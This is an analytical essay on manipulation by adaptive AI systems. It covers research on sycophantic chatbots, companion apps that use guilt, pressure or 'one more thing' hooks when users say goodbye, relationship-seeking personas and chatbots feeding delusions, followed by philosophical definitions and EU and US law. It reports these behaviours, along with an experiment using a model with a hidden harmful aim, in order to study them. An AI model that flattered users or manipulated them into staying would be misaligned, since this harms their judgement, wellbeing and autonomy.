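The case resembles the experiments of Williams and colleagues, but here the model flattered users in general, which made the flattery easy to notice. Users and journalists would have had much more trouble spotting a model that flattered only one person in fifty. The update also changed several things at once, so OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

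### When users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, so the software can detect when they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations in three data sets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

Researchers had GPT-4o play a user who chats with a companion app for four exchanges and then says goodbye, repeating this 200 times on each of six apps. The share of replies to the goodbye that used guilt, pressure or a hook to keep the user talking was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

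The audit recorded the apps' replies but didn't determine what caused them. Companies that earn money from longer use have a reason to encourage such replies, but a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might produce them without being optimised to do so. Chai had published its method for increasing retention and still had the lowest rate of these replies among the five apps, so a commercial goal alone doesn't predict how an app handles goodbyes.

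De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work on people. They paid 1,161 American adults to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and choose a farewell message. Each person got one of six replies and could then leave or carry on for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
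| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A promise of "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led people to send more messages in all five manipulative conditions. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and more than two fifths were polite about it. A company that counted messages would have recorded these extra messages as higher engagement.

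The polite goodbye also closed the conversation, while most of the other replies invited an answer. A friendly question without any pressure might also have kept some people talking, but the experiment didn't include one. So it shows that these replies prolong a conversation, but not how much of the effect comes from the emotional pressure.

In a final experiment, the tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. Companies may still not abandon the tactics altogether, because the hook based on curiosity kept people longest. A company that tested many farewells could well drop the needy messages and keep the ones that make users curious.

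### Flattery and people's judgement

Flattery can also affect how people treat each other. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. These were GPT-4o and others of its time, and newer models may score differently. Across several sets of questions, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave them 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had answered every one with a clear yes, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

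Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight exchanges with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

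In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger, and a neutral tone did not reduce them. People rated the advice lower when a label said a machine had written it, but it influenced them just as much. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

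These results strongly suggest that a developer who follows users' ratings will get a more sycophantic chatbot. It is less clear how much harm flattery does compared with no advice, because every participant got either endorsement or disapproval. Neutral replies weren't used because readers tended to take them as approval. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so a person who became less willing to apologise was not necessarily mistaken. The word "dependence" in the title refers to people's stated wish to return, which is much weaker than being unable to stop.

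More serious cases are harder to study by experiment. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which users had developed delusional beliefs. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, and sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's ideas. The researchers chose these logs because something had gone wrong, so the logs can't show how common such spirals are, or whether the same people would have become unwell without a chatbot. Some cases of harm have led to lawsuits.

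### Loneliness and attachment

A survey at the start of one British trial found that a third of adults had turned to chatbots for company in the past year. De Freitas and colleagues had earlier found that talking to a companion chatbot can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. Longer trials can test whether the relief lasts and whether people become attached to the chatbot.

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They reported that participants were slightly less lonely by the end but also spent slightly less time with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

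People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels on these measures. This is a correlation, and the causation could easily be reversed, since someone having a bad month may have more time and more reason to talk to a chatbot. Average use was only about five minutes a day and average dependence was low, so most participants were not close to using it compulsively.

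The trial randomly assigned people to type, talk to a neutral voice, or talk to a voice designed to be emotionally engaging. Those with the engaging voice used the chatbot most, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, yet they were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed for the same length of time. Fang and colleagues found that the advantages of voice faded among heavier users. Comparing people at equal usage can also mislead, because the voice itself increased usage and the comparison leaves out any harm caused by the extra minutes.

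In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's personality more precisely. They added a pattern of numbers to the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship. The five versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these versions and had them chat with it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

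The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the colder ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +6 |
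| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14 |

People therefore grew used to the charm while becoming more attached. The relationship-seeking versions improved mood a little immediately after a conversation, but this benefit also shrank, and after four weeks they had made no measurable difference to emotional health or loneliness. Participants who discussed personal topics ended up very slightly worse off emotionally than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect the personal conversations were a missed opportunity rather than directly harmful, because people who had these conversations for a month felt about the same as others who had used the chatbot only once.

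About 23% of participants grew sadder about the conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. Kirk and colleagues call this a sign of dependency, and estimate that a relationship-seeking chatbot produces it in one extra person for every 23 who use it instead of a colder one. The label may be too strong, because sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, and people often feel a little sad when something regular ends. The researchers also set how long people talked, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone would have gone on to use the chatbot more than they wanted.

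The chatbot's appeal and users' attachment to it both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and people found the warmest version off-putting. A developer who adjusted a chatbot's warmth to get the best ratings would therefore end up near the setting that creates the most attachment, even without intending to. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from neutral to that setting.

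Affirmation from chatbots affects people differently. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed six months of posts from a large Reddit community about ChatGPT. Many users found the praise irritating and had found ways to suppress it, such as asking about their own work as if someone else had written it. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sometimes wanted the affirmation and said it helped them. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) collected users' accounts of seeking emotional support from chatbots. One person said that in a worse state she "could have easily gotten sucked into some of that".

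The people who get the most comfort from an agreeable chatbot may therefore be the ones it can most easily mislead. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve wellbeing, distinguishes supporting a person from endorsing their beliefs. A chatbot can tell a frightened user that her fear sounds exhausting without agreeing that her neighbours are spying on her. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether she was rewarding the support or the agreement, so training on it tends to produce both.

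### What developers say they optimise for

Chai's researchers stated their goal openly in 2023, writing that commercial companies often aim to optimise retention. OpenAI's May 2025 account lists several criteria: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The list doesn't show how much users' approval counts when it conflicts with the other criteria.

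Some researchers inside the industry think that immediate approval still counts for too much. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google Research and Google DeepMind, argues that current training methods rely heavily on short-term preferences. The researchers say chatbots have real benefits, including less loneliness and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, and report that people who already have some social contact may also benefit over the long term. But they worry that a rating given straight after a reply can't reflect a skill or friendship that weakens over the following year. The argument is their own and doesn't represent Google's policy.

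In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The British trial partly supports this, because ratings from the twentieth session would have favoured the relationship-seeking chatbots much less than ratings from the first.

Optimising over a longer period could also make matters worse, since the system in the gardening example changed the woman's tastes only when it planned far enough ahead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) warns that changing how a system is trained can expose incentives of this kind that previously had no effect. Developers can reduce the risk by using later ratings only to choose between finished models, not to train them. Even then, the choice depends heavily on what they ask users. After a month, participants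 in the British trial enjoyed the relationship-seeking chatbots less than they had at first but wanted AI companionship more than users of the colder versions did. Developers who chose between the chatbots by asking about future demand would therefore have favoured the ones that had helped to create that demand.

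## When does managing someone's state become manipulation?

A chatbot that makes people want more chatbots looks manipulative. A game that secretly slows a boulder for a struggling player also influences her, but few people would object. Philosophers disagree about what separates such cases, and most of their definitions of manipulation start from human manipulators, who have motives that software may lack.

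### Four accounts and their counterexamples

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives someone reasons, and from coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that manipulation differs from both because it is hidden. They define it as intentionally steering someone's decisions by exploiting a weakness in how she makes them, when she isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily discover it. This explains why people who find out later "feel played". The definition also fits adaptive software, which can learn one person's weak points and adjust itself to them while she uses it.

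The usual counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden is an open guilt trip. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, repeats a case in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. His tactic is obvious, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that people in such cases usually tried to hide their tactics and failed, so they only attempted to manipulate. That explanation seems weak here, since the father hid nothing and got what he wanted. Klenk adds that if manipulation must be hidden, whether it happened depends on how alert the victim was. Governments might then prefer educating victims to restraining manipulators.

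A second account holds that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as many people believe. Gorin (2014) objects in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that manipulation can help someone reason. Patients respond differently to "90% survive" and "10% die", although the two mean the same thing. A doctor might exploit this to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that fits her own considered judgement. Some influences that don't appeal to reason are also harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of graphic smoking warnings, which can move people who learn nothing new from them.

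The third account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient can still refuse, but doing so is awkward. This account covers nagging and guilt trips but misses trickery. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, plants a handkerchief to make Othello jealous without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore treat it as only one form of manipulation.

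On Klenk's own account, influence is manipulative if the influencer picks whatever method works, without caring whether it shows the person any reasons to do what the influencer wants. Both Iago and the father meet this condition, but so does a parent who sings to get a toddler into the bath. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children and suspects that this is often permissible. Designers of adaptive agents choose most changes in tempo, difficulty or timing for their effect, so a definition this broad covers them all and doesn't help anyone decide which to object to.

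Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator moves someone away from what the manipulator considers ideal for that person. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, objects with the hypothetical case of a narcissist who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve him. On Noggle's definition, the narcissist could never manipulate anyone. A designer who sincerely believed that people are best off using her app would not count as a manipulator either, for the same reason.

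AI researchers also define manipulation differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, whereas *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. If a user sees through a needy farewell message, a test based on the first definition might miss it, while one based on the second might count it.

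### Can software manipulate without intending to?

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, propose looking at four things: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence someone's state if doing so can increase its reward. If a companion app is rewarded for minutes of use, it may get more reward by making users feel guilty about leaving. The incentive doesn't mean the app will do this, because it may never learn the tactic during training.

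Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Intent in this sense doesn't require consciousness. They want to distinguish a systematic pattern from a message the system tried once at random. One promising test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

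Suppose a companion app has learned to send guilt-inducing farewells. Its developers repeat the training with simulated users who ignore guilt but keep talking when they get a cliffhanger. If the new version sends cliffhangers, the training process is selecting messages because they keep people talking. If it still sends guilt-inducing farewells, it may just be imitating romantic fiction. A test like this could help answer the question that the audit of farewells left open.

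Covertness is the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. When she is aware of the influence, they call it persuasion if she meaningfully agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. Coercion is a poor label for a companion app that acts needy, since the user can close the app whenever she likes.

EU law also makes harm part of its test, but harm is difficult to measure because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. For a feed, the comparison might be random posts, posts in chronological order, or no feed at all, and each could give a different answer. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn, and that such software would be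 useless if it didn't change what pupils believe.

Another approach is to ask whether the designer was at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries variations of an interface and keeps those that increase use. It could arrive at tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. On one view, the algorithm manipulates because its designer didn't take enough care to prevent such tactics. That seems a sensible standard for companies, since it doesn't excuse a designer who never checked what the algorithm had learned.

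### Four cases

The table applies the accounts to four adaptive agents. Where an answer depends on the details, it gives the detail that matters.

| Account | Focus assistant the user asked for | Game that secretly eases a level | Tutor that secretly reads brain signals | Companion that discourages leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if it exploits a weakness to keep her playing | Unclear, because only the sensing is hidden | Only if it hides its method or motive |
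| Subverting reason | No, if it supports her own decision | Yes, if a false belief keeps her playing | No, if it explains things more clearly | Usually |
| Pressure | Only if it nags or shames her | No | No | Usually |
| Indifference to reasons | Often | Yes | Only if it ignores whether she understands | Yes |
| Carroll and colleagues | No, if she understands and agrees | Probably, if it is rewarded for rounds played | Depends on the reward and any harm | Probably, but covertness is in doubt |

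The accounts come closest to agreeing about the focus assistant and the companion. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) says influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and allows informed refusal. A focus assistant can meet all three conditions, while a companion that pleads with a user to stay makes refusal harder.

Even the focus assistant can go wrong when its user asks in the morning to be kept at work until six, then tries to stop at four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a friend who manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. The friend supports a decision she made freely, but another way would still have been better. The assistant can do better by reminding the user of her plan and asking whether she still wants to follow it, since she may have a headache that the plan didn't allow for. Shaming her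 into continuing would be pressure, even though she asked for help.

The game is harder to judge. Slowing a boulder changes the player's situation and needn't interfere with her thinking. But if she keeps playing because she believes she has improved, a false belief is influencing her choice. Most people accept trickery in games, such as a footballer's feint. That acceptance extends less easily to a publisher that wants to prolong play, because the player hasn't agreed to compete with the publisher. Electronic Arts made hidden changes of this kind to keep people playing, but a studio could make the same changes just to help people get through a level, so the change alone doesn't determine whether the player has a complaint.

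The student can see the tutor's lesson but not why it changed. NeuroChat's participants knew they were wearing a headband but didn't know that the tutor was adapting to them. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can be unaware of a system's decision procedure, its training or its existence, and that it is unclear which kind of ignorance makes influence covert. Hidden help isn't always manipulation. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists in an operation without the patient noticing. If the tutor gives a clearer explanation because the student seems lost, and the explanation shows her why the answer is right, that isn't manipulation even under his broad account.

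Secretly reading someone's brain signals may still be wrong because it invades her privacy. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is always wrong because it violates some other right, such as privacy. Her view fits the tutor well but the companion less well, since it isn't obvious which right a guilt trip violates.

De Freitas and colleagues sorted companions' replies to farewells into six types, including some that ignored the goodbye. In their experiment, the promise of "one more thing" kept people longest. This tactic is also one of the hardest to classify, because it is deceptive if the companion has nothing to add, but more like a cliffhanger at the end of a chapter, which readers generally enjoy, if the companion has something interesting to say. A definition of manipulation that covers only lies and pressure could therefore exclude the message that prolongs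 conversations most.

### What if disclosure spoils the effect?

Some adaptations seem to depend on secrecy. A player who sees "We have made this level easier for you" may enjoy winning less, and a patient who knows that her calming music responds to her pulse may start worrying about her pulse. Announcing every change could therefore remove a benefit the person wants.

It is also a warning sign if an adaptation works only when users don't know about it. According to the philosopher Alan Strudler, it is manipulation if a chain of events changes someone's behaviour as intended "only because the person is unaware of that chain". A designer can check this by telling some users about an adaptation and measuring whether it still works. The adaptive clock described earlier still worked when users were told about it.

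Disclosure can also protect people. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a language model for advice while it pursued a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface designed to counter the manipulation by identifying and explaining the model's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's aim than those of people without the interface. The experiment can't show how people would react to disclosures about a harmless adaptation, because every participant talked to a manipulative model.

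The form of the disclosure matters too. In earlier interviews by Smith and colleagues, the 12 participants rarely used a panel listing every tactic because it contained too much information. They paid more attention to short tags under individual messages. One said the tags clarified "the feeling that it was trying to push me". Smith and colleagues also cite research in which people recognised manipulation without changing their behaviour, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A warning alone therefore doesn't make the influence acceptable.

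General consent in advance is a possible compromise. People who buy tickets for a horror film agree to be frightened without knowing when, and a player could similarly agree to hidden changes in difficulty. But her consent covers only the purpose she was told about, so agreeing to "we may adjust levels to help you progress" doesn't cover adjustments meant to keep her playing. The two aims can conflict, as they do on the last level in Electronic Arts' equations. A sentence buried in the terms of service isn't enough, because she can't agree to something she never noticed.

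Telling the player afterwards preserves the surprise and gives her a chance to object. At the end of a session, a game could show her which levels it had made easier. This can't undo the influence, and it may spoil her pride in a win she has already celebrated. It also comes too late for someone who spent money because of the adaptation. Still, expecting to publish such a list could restrain designers, since they have a good reason to change the system if they think players will feel manipulated when they read it.

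The right to switch adaptation off matters most once people know it is on, and they must be free to use it. A pupil can't freely refuse brain sensing if the only alternative is a much worse lesson. Similarly, an AI companion shouldn't plead with a user who tries to turn that behaviour off.

Together, the three safeguards could make hidden difficulty changes fair in a game played for fun. They are less necessary for the tutor, because a clear explanation should still help a student who knows why she is getting it. The tutor's designers should simply tell her about the sensor and ask permission. Someone might also consent to a needy companion, for example as part of a romantic drama, but that consent wouldn't cover using the character's distress to sell her a subscription.

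### Is an engineered state good for the person?

A pleasant feeling can be worth having even if someone arranged it. People use coffee to feel alert and hot baths to relax, and they don't think the alertness or relaxation is fake. If a meditation app lowers a user's heart rate before bed, she gets the calm she wanted.

Other feelings are partly about the world and can be mistaken. Pride in beating a level includes the belief that one beat it, and feeling understood includes the belief that someone understands. In Noggle's early account, an emotion likewise falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Calm suits someone trying to sleep, but not someone who has just smelled gas. An agent that kept its user calm in both situations would meet its target but might put her in danger.

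In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. He argued that most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. Someone who thinks only feelings matter can reply that this reluctance is a prejudice. The designer of an adaptive agent doesn't have to settle that dispute. She can ask whether users care about the achievement or only the feeling, and avoid faking the achievement for those who care about it.

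### Can later approval justify the influence?

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want to be influenced, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change. But the influence may have produced that approval. For example, the relationship-seeking chatbots in the British trial increased people's wish for AI companionship, so that wish is not by itself evidence in the chatbots' favour.

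Ignoring such approval altogether would be too strict. Someone who is taken to her first opera against her will and comes to love it has also been changed by the thing she approves of. Education often works this way, since a pupil may not see the value of algebra until she has learned some.

One way to judge how much weight to give people's approval of an influence is to ask whether they would have approved of a different one too. Suppose an app can interest people in either gardening or political arguments, and 90% are glad afterwards whichever it chooses. Their approval gives the app no reason to prefer one to the other. If 90% are glad of gardening but only 40% are glad of the arguments, that is some evidence in favour of gardening. Even then, the app may just be better at making people content with gardening, so approval shouldn't be the only evidence.

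A person's approval of an influence also counts for more if it survives a period without that influence and an honest explanation of how it worked. A former pupil can learn how her teacher got her interested in algebra and still be grateful. A user who is glad of a companion app's declarations of love might feel differently after a month away, or after learning that the app selected them because they lengthened conversations. But the most dependent users may be the least willing to take that month away, so a study that relied on volunteers could miss the users whose answers matter most.

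### Don't teachers and musicians do the same?

Defenders of adaptive agents can reply that people shape each other's states all the time. Teachers tell jokes when a class is flagging, architects make libraries quiet, and musicians build tension and release it. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation, in a broad sense that includes soothing someone's insecurities, helps social life run smoothly and isn't typically bad.

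This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that managing someone's state is wrong in itself, but it doesn't justify every way of doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds to a similar argument, that some influence is unavoidable, with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

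Adaptive agents also differ from most musicians and architects in how they influence people. A pianist plays the same piece to the whole audience, and everyone can hear what she is doing. An agent can try thousands of small variations and keep whatever works on one listener, who never hears the alternatives. An agent rewarded for each minute of listening would have an incentive to keep postponing the end of the piece.

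A good private teacher is a closer comparison, because she adapts to one pupil, often without explaining why. But the pupil can ask, and the teacher normally wants the pupil to manage without her eventually, which is not an aim of an agent rewarded for return visits. *Responsible Personalisation* warns that the risks are greatest in long-term use, where personalised influence can accumulate.

How much people's autonomy suffers in practice is still uncertain. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that philosophers can't establish this by definition and need empirical tests. One test of a focus assistant would be to switch it off after several months and see whether its users can still decide what to work on and when to stop.

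## What do laws and courts require?

The European Union bans the most harmful kinds of AI manipulation in advance. American states mostly regulate particular features, such as feeds for minors, or sue companies after people have allegedly been harmed. Hardly any of these rules mention adaptation itself, and the same control loop can be legal in a meditation app and illegal in a school.

### The EU ban on manipulation

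Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's guidelines divide it into four conditions, and an authority has to show all of them:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal techniques (such as images too brief to notice), purposefully manipulative techniques or deceptive ones.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made.
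- The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The authority also needs a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden or intended. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban requires neither, and it can protect people who notice a technique but can't resist it. One of the Commission's examples of unintended manipulation is a system that learns manipulative techniques because people rate them highly during training, much as the chatbots trained on simulated approval did. If the manipulation is merely incidental, a provider that took proper precautions does not breach the ban,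 but one that never tested for manipulation has a weaker defence.

Harm is probably the hardest condition to prove. The Act doesn't define "significant harm", so the Commission lists factors to consider, including how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it builds up over time. In the Commission's examples, a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour could cause significant harm. A companion app that uses a human-like personality to keep people engaged is outside the ban if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The ban also doesn't cover a music service that infers listeners' moods and picks songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones.

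In the farewell experiment, a companion's promise of "one more thing" in reply to a goodbye delayed people by less than two minutes on average, which few people would call significant harm. To establish such harm, an authority would need evidence of how hundreds of these delays affect a dependent user, which the experiment didn't measure.

A system can also fall outside the ban if its users consent. The Commission gives the example of a language-learning program that uses subliminal techniques, which it does not consider manipulative if users are told about the techniques and freely agree to them. The same reasoning could apply to a game that makes hidden changes in difficulty, if players agree to them in advance.

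### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. An authority must again show that the system materially distorts behaviour, or aims to, and that significant harm is at least reasonably likely. The authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, because the Act assumes these groups are already less able to make one.

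One of the Commission's examples, very close to the agents described here, is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and creates personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The possible harms include lost sleep, poor concentration and worse results at school. The guidelines distinguish this from ordinary games and learning apps, and from efforts to engage children that respect their autonomy and don't lead to significant harm. A designer therefore can't tell from the reward schedule alone whether a game is legal.

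Temporary unemployment may count as a specific social or economic situation, but loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely. An authority that wanted to stop a companion app from exploiting lonely adults would therefore have to use the first ban and prove that the app impaired their decisions. This distinction seems awkward, since lonely people are among the most likely users of a companion app.

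### A classroom tutor that reads attention

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless they are intended for medical or safety reasons. An authority doesn't have to prove manipulation or harm to enforce the ban. There is no exception for consent, so a school can't avoid the ban by having parents sign a form.

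Suppose a school wants a tutor that watches pupils through a webcam and changes the lesson when they seem bored. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes processed data about a person's face, body or behaviour. Inferring boredom from a face fits that definition. The guidelines also treat a school's use of emotion recognition to infer pupils' interest and attention as banned, although attention is less obviously an emotion. The tutor is therefore illegal unless the school can show a real medical or safety purpose, which does not include improving marks.

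Small changes to the tutor would change the answer.

| Version of the tutor | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| A school's tutor infers boredom or attention from faces | Banned |
| A school's tutor counts wrong answers and makes the next question easier | Allowed, because it infers skill and not emotion |
| A school's eye-tracker records where pupils look and infers nothing about their feelings | Allowed |
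| An adult uses the face-reading tutor at home, with no school or employer involved | Allowed, with a duty to inform |
| A school requires its students to use that same home tutor | Banned |

The ban is harder to apply to systems that read brain signals. The Act's introductory text excludes physical states such as fatigue and pain from its idea of emotion. A headband that detected only tiredness might therefore be legal in a school, while one that detected boredom would not be, even if both used the same brain waves. NeuroChat's designers relabelled an engagement score as cognitive load for other reasons, but a school that did this to avoid the ban would be taking a considerable risk.

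Where emotion recognition is legal, Article 50 requires the organisation using it to inform the people exposed to it. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. A notice that the system is operating may satisfy the rule even if it doesn't tell learners that the tutor adapts to them. NeuroChat's participants didn't know this about their tutor.

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The amendment kept all the existing bans and added two, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material, which have applied since 2 December 2026. It also delayed the duties for many "high-risk" systems, including some used in education and employment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains.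 Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. An AI tutor that steers pupils' learning by evaluating their results is probably in this group. Its makers would therefore have until December 2027 to meet the Act's detailed requirements on matters such as risk management and human oversight, but banned systems remain illegal in the meantime.

### Addictive design in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through the design of their interfaces. Very large platforms must also assess and reduce the risks from their design, including their recommendation algorithms. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations breached the DSA. TikTok can respond to this accusation before any final decision.

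The DSA leaves large gaps for adaptive agents. It applies to online platforms, so a single-player game or a stand-alone tutor may fall outside it. Its ban on manipulative interfaces also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a new proposal would extend a similar ban to every trader with an online interface.

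The Commission published that proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), it and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate the Digital Fairness Act. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, and fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

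Article 17 of the proposal covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some AI interactions. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies would have to let users switch off features that they designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. The proposal would also ban paid loot boxes for under-18s, along with paying to win or progress.

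The proposal specifies that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an existing interpretation that the proposal would write into law. Under this interpretation, consumer law could apply to a system like Electronic Arts' optimiser even if players spent nothing.

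An off switch leaves users to disable attention-maximising features themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered turning these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Of the respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted the features off until users chose them. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, also worries that companies could use the switch as a defence. The proposal doesn't settle whether a manipulative feature could still be illegal if users can turn it off.

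The default setting could matter more than whether the switch exists. In the 2020 experiment, researchers guided the people who benefited from app limits through the settings, but a company that loses money whenever someone finds the switch has little reason to offer the same help.

### Verdicts, settlements and allegations in the United States

Two American juries found against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about children's safety on its platforms, and set penalties of $375 million. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said the platforms had addicted her as a child. Her case concerned features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, and the jury awarded her $6 million. Both companies said they would appeal.

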